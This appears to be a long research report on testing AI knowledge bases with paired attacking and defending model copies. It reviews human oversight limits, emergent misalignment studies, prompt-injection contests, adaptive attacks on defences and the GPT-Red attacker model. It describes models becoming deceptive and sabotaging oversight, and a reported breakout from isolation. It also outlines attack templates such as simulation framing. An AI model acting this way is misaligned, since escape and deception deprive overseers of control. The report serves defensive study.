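The main remedy is to send reviewers fewer proposals. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe, because a tired reviewer is more likely to let a dangerous action through. The *Singapore Consensus* cites Microsoft's similar view that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. If nine of the 15 proposals were easy to undo and broke none of the test questions, the university could let them take effect for a trial period and check them in a weekly batch. Reviewers with five hours could then spend 50 minutes on each of the other six. But the test questions might miss the people who lose access, so somebody has to watch for complaints about the nine.

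### Reviewers who miss planted errors

To measure how many unsound proposals a reviewer catches, the university can plant some with known faults, a check that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends for AI output generally. Approval rates cannot show this, because nobody knows how many of the real proposals were unsound. The system must never apply a planted proposal, even if the reviewer approves it.

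Testing a reviewer with two known faults a week would add about 40 minutes of work. A reviewer who caught 14 of 20 over ten weeks could have a true catch rate of about 48% to 85%, so the check is too imprecise to rank good reviewers. It identifies very poor review sooner, because someone who catches 70% of faults would miss five in a row only about 0.2% of the time.

Some of the planted faults should require knowledge of the university to spot. Otherwise they might resemble the swapped digits that most people caught in *Bias in the Loop*, and the test would overstate the reviewer's ability. Planted errors may not make people more careful. In that experiment, some participants saw three wrong figures first and others saw three right ones, but the two groups checked the rest about equally well. A bonus for the most accurate tenth didn't help either. Participants never learned which answers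 they had got wrong, so the university should show reviewers the faults they missed, though whether this works is untested.

### Persuasive proposals and one-sided accounts

A defending copy can write a convincing case for a bad restriction. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that academic reviewers should mostly disregard the quality of the prose, because AI has made good writing so easy to produce that it no longer distinguishes sound work from poor work. The same reasoning applies to proposed restrictions. The university can test whether polished writing sways its reviewers by planting the same fault in a polished proposal and a plain one, and giving them to different reviewers. If the polished version passes more often, the writing is affecting decisions.

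A fuller explanation from the defending copy may not help the reviewer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone, but other research found that explanations can increase over-reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly concludes that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. The proposal should therefore be short, follow a fixed format, and link each claim to a test the reviewer can rerun. Training should never reward the defending copy for winning approval, because that would teach it to persuade.

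Even a reviewer who can run tests may choose the wrong ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced faults without any visible sign. When they missed a fault, they were often very confident, and many of their checks were too general to expose the faults. The file should suggest a specific check, such as asking the assistant the disability team's question with the restriction on.

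A reviewer who sees only the defending copy's account can miss whatever it leaves out. One sign of this is that her written reasons never mention a fact from outside the proposal. The attack record and the owner's objection help, and ratings from other developers' models might too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, averaged from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both aids together, so the ratings may not account for the whole improvement. The university's reviewer also could not learn about the disability team from such ratings, so the schedule's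 owner should see every proposal before the decision.

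## The danger of the misusing copy itself

By the time a reviewer decides who may see the exam schedule, the university already has a plan for stealing the exam papers, a model that can write more plans, and a list of restricted documents that would help a thief choose what to look for.

The record of successful routes is the easiest of these to abuse, because using it takes no technical skill. Closing a route makes its entry less dangerous, but some routes stay open. In the earlier invented example, the university's reviewer wrongly rejects about 1.35 sound restrictions a day, so after a year the record would contain nearly 500 routes that still work. Old routes may also work on other systems. When OpenAI replayed attacks from *GPT-Red*'s training against several versions of GPT, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often against the earlier GPT-5 models.

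A thief could copy the weights onto a memory stick. The adapters in La Malfa and colleagues' largest experiment had about 250 million weights, which take up roughly 500 megabytes at two bytes each. The thief would also need the original model, but anyone can download that if its developer has published it.

Even if nobody steals anything, training a model for misuse may change how it behaves in other ways.

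### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment.

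*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments from the original study. One model learned from secure code, and the other learned from the same flawed code, but its users asked for the flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the second model's answers could be explained without assuming bad intentions.

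OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong answers in any one of the eight made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

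Wang and colleagues' results for helpful-only models matter most here, because a misusing copy would often start as one. Before fine-tuning on bad advice, a helpful-only GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, mostly in a few narrow areas. Afterward, it was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version given the same fine-tuning. When they used reinforcement learning instead, on the reasoning model o3-mini, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Training a helpful-only model with reinforcement learning is also the most obvious way to make a misusing copy.

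*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists replications of the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and notes that the smallest possible kind of adapter is enough to cause it. Keeping the misusing copy in an adapter protects the original model, but the copy can still become misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

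### Why it happens, and how solid the finding is

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was active on text by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

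One explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pre-training text, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a villain character because that character makes those answers more likely, and this strengthens the villain's other habits too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found supporting evidence in four models with public weights. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the web documents most closely linked to those features contained stories about villains and domination.

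If this is right, it may be hard to teach a copy only misuse. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn a narrow task equally well while behaving better elsewhere, and found no strong example. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites research that found broad misalignment easier to induce than narrow misalignment. One possible remedy is to penalize the copy during training when its output drifts too far from the original model's.

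The measured misalignment rates can understate how much a model has changed. Under the usual thresholds, which *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) sets out, an answer counts as misaligned if a judge scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A model whose answers all fell from 90 to 35 for alignment would therefore still have a misalignment rate of zero. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed, and that a low rate can hide a large change in one behaviour.

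The effect can also depend on trivial features of the data. Wang and colleagues found that fewer than 200 examples of secure code almost completely restored a misaligned GPT-4o. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reported similarly quick recoveries, but traced them largely to the length of the answers in the training data. Once the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. So it is well established that emergent misalignment can happen, but its rate in one experiment is a poor guide to its rate in another.

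### What it means for a copy trained to attack

The insecure-code model worked against the users it was supposed to help by writing flaws they hadn't requested. A misusing copy attacks a practice store because its operators asked it to, which is closer to the control in which users requested the flaws. The copy could therefore behave much better than the insecure-code model.

However, Dubiński and colleagues found that this kind of framing can hide misalignment instead of preventing it. When they repeated the control with GPT-4.1, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, by mentioning class materials and legitimate purposes, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

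Developers can deliberately use a similar framing, called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions present the bad behaviour as acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested it on models that learned to reward hack, or get high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring. Models that learned this without an inoculation prompt became more misaligned, while those trained with one were misaligned about as rarely as models that had never learned to cheat. Attackers such as the misusing copy can also learn to exploit their judges, as GPT-Red's predecessors did, so a more reliable judge might also keep the copy better behaved.

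Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculation prompt can become a trigger for misaligned behavior. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that told it to do so but to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. With that prompt in place, the model gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions when another model had written its training answers, and to 11.6% when it had written them itself. The lower figure is probably more relevant to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts.

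For an ordinary chatbot, the danger is that a rare prompt sets off the bad behaviour. A misusing copy's trigger would be present in every task, because its normal instructions are to look for ways to misuse new knowledge.

OpenAI mixed ordinary training tasks into *GPT-Red*'s training to preserve its ability to follow instructions, work interactively and be honest. This is not evidence that GPT-Red avoided emergent misalignment. Mixed training can also leave misalignment that certain prompts trigger. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code.

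Deception would do the most damage to the two-copy method, because a misusing copy that left its best routes out of the record would make a dangerous document look safe. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, even though they scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Testers should therefore measure deception separately, under the copy's normal instructions, and compare the copy with one trained to search for something harmless, such as the invented treasure. They should also read some of the misusing copy's reasoning, because Wang and colleagues' misaligned models sometimes wrote in theirs that they were playing a "bad boy" or another character.

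### Keeping the copy contained

OpenAI uses *GPT-Red* only internally and keeps it separate from the models it deploys, so that attackers cannot get the malicious abilities it was trained to have. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, describes this as a refusal to release a model that works too well. The title is a little unfair, since OpenAI withheld the model but published the training method and examples of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted.

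*Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) proposes a single model with a harmful mode that testers can switch on, so they don't need a separate attacker. But if the museum used such a model for its assistant, a visitor who learned how to switch modes could use the harmful one too.

Separate storage does not help if the copy can escape its test environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, models with reduced safeguards got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their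 test environments.

A misusing copy also runs with reduced safeguards, so it should have no live network connection, and people should regularly test whether its isolation works. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on the company's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The museum should therefore monitor the copy at least as closely as it monitors the assistant that visitors use. If the museum wants a second attacker from another developer, it should run that model on the same isolated machines.

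Using simulated targets protects bystanders. When GPT-Red attacked the real office vending machine, one of its goals was to cancel another customer's order, and it succeeded. The museum could also disguise the facts in its practice store, for example by moving every date by the same secret number of weeks. The copy could still discover that the calendar and floor plans reveal a vulnerable night, but its record would name the wrong night. The disguise would fail if the copy could work out the shift from a clue such as a public holiday, so somebody would have to check for such clues.

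Published advice on storage is less specific. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) recommends keeping attack prompts, training records and saved versions of an attacker in controlled settings for authorised testing. A reasonable version for the museum would be:

| Stored material | Who needs it | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the misusing copy | The testing program and the few people who maintain it | When a new version replaces them and no test still needs the old one |
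| Routes that worked | The testing program, the defending copy and anyone investigating a route | When the museum no longer holds the information the route uses |
| Failed attempts | People checking why the copy failed | After a few months |
| Reasons for restrictions | Reviewers and the documents' owners | When the restriction ends and nobody can still appeal |

The testing program can rerun the routes that worked and report only whether each one still succeeds, so most staff never need to read the routes. The museum should keep the record and the weights in separate places with separate permissions. Deleting the weights achieves little if a thief can use the record to train them again.

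Deletion should also stop after an incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on six days in total that three investigators spent at OpenAI, and appeared on 26 August, weeks after the breach. The investigators would have had much less evidence if OpenAI had deleted its records within days.

The record must also stay out of the knowledge base, or the assistant could retrieve a plan for the theft when a visitor asks about alarms. If the assistant learns from its own conversations, the practice attacks could also end up in its training data. Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment even when insecure code made up 5% of the training mix. The museum should therefore label every practice conversation and exclude it from the assistant's training updates.

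The list of restrictions is harder to hide. Telling a visitor that the alarm calendar is restricted reveals that it exists. The assistant could reply to visitors as if it had no such document and explain the restriction only to signed-in staff.

### Prompting a copy instead of training one

The museum could avoid creating new weights by instructing an existing model to look for misuse. A thief would gain very little by stealing the instructions. But the record of routes would be just as dangerous. If the museum needed a helpful-only model to avoid refusals, it would still have to guard that model too.

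Prompting also carries less risk of emergent misalignment, but does not remove it. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that putting harmful answers in a model's prompt did not by itself make the model broadly misaligned. In some models, misalignment rose when the prompt presented those answers as behaviour to continue instead of evidence to consult. The museum should therefore give the copy past attacks as a file to study, never as its own earlier replies. Any change in behaviour will probably disappear when the session ends, unless the copy can write to memory.

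The main argument for training is that a prompted copy may miss difficult routes. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with a prompted GPT-5.5 on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones.

Developers who do train a copy may not need to start from a helpful-only model. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that a safety-trained model can become an effective red-teamer. Given Wang and colleagues' results with o3-mini, a safety-trained model may be the safer starting point for reinforcement learning, as long as testers check whether the copy still refuses some goals.

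The museum can use planted routes to decide whether training a copy for misuse is worthwhile. Suppose a prompted copy finds 150 of 200 planted routes and a trained copy finds 170. A developer testing an update to a model with millions of users might reasonably decide that the 20 extra routes justify having to guard the new weights. The museum would probably do better to keep the prompted copy and add an attacker from another developer, which might find some of those 20 routes without being trained for misuse.

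## Comparison with standard red-teaming

The museum has other ways to find out whether its alarm calendar would help a thief. It could hire security experts to attack the assistant, offer the public prizes for breaking it, or run an automated attack program against it. It could also ask volunteers to plan a theft from a practice museum, with and without the calendar. These methods differ in what they find and miss, how much they cost, how long they take, and whether they lead to a fix.

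### Experts and public contests

Expert testers are most useful when nobody knows what to look for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that red-teaming of GPT-4o's speech feature found cases where the model unintentionally imitated the user's own voice. A misusing copy that works through a list of goals would probably have missed this, because the list would not have included it.

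Expert testing is also slow. OpenAI writes in its announcement of *GPT-Red* that the time needed to design and run human exercises limits how quickly it can find new failures and build safeguards against them. If the museum could afford one expert test a year, a calendar added a week after the test would go untested for almost a year. An expert can recommend a repair, but someone still has to apply it and check that it works.

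A public contest brings in many more people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in 2025 with $40,000 in prizes. Participants had to use prompt injection to make an AI agent do something harmful without its final reply revealing the attack. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. That is about $4.60 in prize money per successful attack, though the organisers also had to build 41 scenarios and run the models.

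A contest also attracts a few unusually good attackers. In one attack template, the attacker told the model it was inside a simulation. With small changes, this template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Four people wrote all the attacks in the four most widely applicable groups. A museum that hired one tester would probably not hire one of those four.

A contest's rules influence what participants look for. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar contest that paid $200 for the shortest working attack in each challenge, so participants kept shortening theirs. The museum could instead pay only for routes that need the new item. But it could not show its real alarm calendar to hundreds of strangers, so it would have to build a practice store with invented facts. A contest also leaves the repairs to someone else. Dziemian and colleagues gave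 each AI company the attacks on its own models, and the company had to work out how to respond.

### Automated attacks on a fixed model

An automated attack program is much faster. In a case study in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), such a system ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in 7,727 trials, or about 11 per attack, and 85% of the attacks succeeded. The most successful method worked 96% of the time but needed about 25 trials per goal, while two others needed about nine. A museum could run a test of this size whenever it added a document.

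Such tests are misleading if the attacks are also fixed. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One of the defences repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, to remind the model of its real task. A standard set of attacks succeeded against defences of this kind as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

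In the search, one language model rewrote earlier attacks, and another scored each new version from 1 to 10. The search kept the strongest and most varied versions for the next round and could query the target up to 800 times. It succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that people had also attacked, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

However, this compares one run of the program with up to several hundred people. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. Human testing therefore did better in this study mostly because there were many testers.

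Some of the defences also interfered with legitimate work. A detector called PIGuard lowered the search attack's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, but it also lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. With the shop's weight of 0.5 on lost answers, the detector would score 29 − 0.5 × 35 = 11.5 points, compared with 29 if only attacks counted.

### GPT-Red against human testers

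OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with people looks far more favourable to automation. The company rebuilt the contest's scenarios on its own systems, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. In its announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* adds that this works "better than humans ever did", which is more than the test can show.

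The 13% figure is hard to reconcile with the original contest. Dziemian and colleagues report that people found at least one working attack in 35% of scenarios against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in a larger share against every other model, including GPT-5.1. The success rate per attempt was at most 8.5% for any model, so it doesn't match the 13% either.

The technical paper on *GPT-Red* describes the results as average attack success rates and reports that OpenAI took a dataset of human-written attacks and had its own models replace them. The 13% is therefore probably the share of those human attacks that worked against GPT-5.1. If so, many of the writers may have been attacking a different model, and the figure does not show how many scenarios a group of people could break if they concentrated on GPT-5.1.

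GPT-Red could also test and revise each attack against GPT-5.1 before submitting it. Contestants could try an attack several times too, but they divided their effort among 13 models whose names they could not see, and GPT-5.1 was included only in the last part of the contest. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 to write a single attack without testing it, the model did about as well as the human testers. It did much better once it could query the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. Repeated access to the target therefore probably explains part of the gap between GPT-Red and people.

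*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found similar mismatches in published tests of jailbreaks. One study had compared the best of 392 answers from its own method with a single answer from a rival method. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a Llama 2 model 160 requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks, also with about 50 attempts. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but repeated attempts may explain much of those jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness.

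OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The human contestants also used GPT-Red's best-known discovery, which is to imitate a model's private reasoning. It was their most successful strategy, although it worked in only 4.3% of the attempts that used it. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that a separate team found a very similar attack at around the same time.

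GPT-Red seems better suited to perfecting attacks than to replacing the people who think of new ones. OpenAI sometimes gives it an attack devised by a person and asks for every variation. The museum could similarly ask an expert for one unusual theft idea and have the misusing copy try it with every relevant document.

GPT-Red also has trouble with attacks that take several turns of conversation, which MIT Technology Review notes human attackers would have little trouble with. OpenAI says it trained GPT-Red less on multi-turn conversations, images and jailbreaks. This weakness matters for a knowledge base because museum visitors ask follow-up questions, and Li and colleagues' human testers recovered unlearned biology knowledge through multi-turn conversations.

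Unlike a contest, GPT-Red led directly to a fix, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on its attacks. MIT Technology Review reports that more than 90% of a set of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked against GPT-5, but fewer than 23% worked against GPT-5.6. For an alarm calendar, though, changing a permission would be much quicker than retraining.

### Why a broken safeguard is not yet a harm

A successful attack shows that a safeguard failed, but it leads to harm only if the answer is correct, adds something the attacker could not easily get elsewhere, and can be used without anyone stopping him. For example, a visitor who tricks the museum's assistant into revealing the alarm dates still has to get past the guards.

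Some attacks counted as successes would do no harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a published test classed as forbidden political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two would clearly be acceptable, and the other seven were borderline. The Llama Scout case study includes a job advertisement with gendered wording alongside much more serious results. A success rate that counts such results equally is a poor measure of danger.

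Prompt injection is closer to harm because the agent itself takes the harmful action. But unlike most real attackers, the contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' study could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. They also note that even a low rate matters for an agent that reads thousands of outside messages a day.

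### Measuring uplift in people

A controlled trial tests directly whether people do better with an AI system than without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

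The participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from. The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions, so Hong and colleagues paid them for about 22,600 hours in total.

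Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 7.5 points. The result is therefore consistent with AI lowering the completion rate by up to about nine points or raising it by up to about six.

Hong and colleagues designed the trial for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its result therefore does not rule out that AI helped.

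The people with AI did tend to get further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step, and 69% of that group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. After the low completion rates became clear, the researchers designed an analysis of all the tasks together. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might instead have made success less likely.

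These results were much weaker than the models' written test scores would suggest. The leading models already beat experts on some biology benchmarks, but novices may not know which questions to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The classifiers were off, so the participants had fewer safeguards to get past than an ordinary user would, but they still finished no more often.

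The trial does not settle how dangerous AI is in biology today. The models are now more than a year old, the participants had only four hours of training in using them, and a skilled attacker might get much more from them. But the laboratory supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The same caution applies to the museum's uplift of 47.5 percentage points, which measures how much the calendar helps a copy of the model rather than a human thief. The museum could measure the effect on people by running a trial with volunteers in a practice museum. If the calendar raised their success rate from 7.5% to 55%, as it did for the copy, a trial with 20 volunteers in each group would detect the difference about nine times in ten. Detecting a small rise would take hundreds of people in each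 group. Either trial could show how serious the problem is, but not what the museum should restrict.

### When the two copies add something

Nobody appears to have tested the two-copy method against these alternatives on the same knowledge base, so its row in the table describes what the design should do.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Cost and speed | Does it yield a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
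| Expert testers | Harms and kinds of attack nobody had listed | Anything added after the test | Expensive, often weeks | Advice that still needs testing |
| Public contest | Rare attacks from very skilled people | Risks in material too private to share | Cheap per attack, but weeks plus preparation | No, only attacks to learn from |
| Automated attacks on a fixed model | Many versions of known attacks | New kinds of attack and often long conversations | Cheap, often hours | Only if someone retrains the model or adds a safeguard |
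| Trial with volunteers | Whether people do better in practice | Small effects and what experts could do | Very expensive, often months | No |
| Misusing and defending copies | Routes that a new item opens | Routes both copies overlook and goals nobody set | Costly to build, then perhaps hours per item plus human review | Yes, a tested restriction for a person to decide on |

The two copies are most likely to be worth building when the knowledge changes often. The museum adds documents every week, which is too often for experts or volunteers to test each one. If it added documents once a year, it would do better to hire an expert each time and avoid guarding a misusing copy.

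A judge must also be able to check the harm. A program can check whether a plan names the right gallery and night, or whether an attacker got into a practice account, but it can't reliably judge whether an answer would humiliate a donor or manipulate a voter. For harms like these, the copies would learn to score well with an unreliable judge, so people should do most of the testing.

Finally, the operator has to be able to apply a restriction quickly and reverse it if it was a mistake. The operator can do this with document permissions, but mostly can't with knowledge in a model's weights. For knowledge in the weights, the misusing copy is mainly useful for deciding whether to accept a training update at all.

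Even where all three conditions hold, the museum should keep some human testing. An expert could set the misusing copy's goals once a year and look for routes it has missed. The museum could also use its planted routes to compare the methods. If a cheap attack program and a careful administrator closed as many planted routes as the two copies did, without blocking more ordinary questions, the museum would not need to train a model for misuse.
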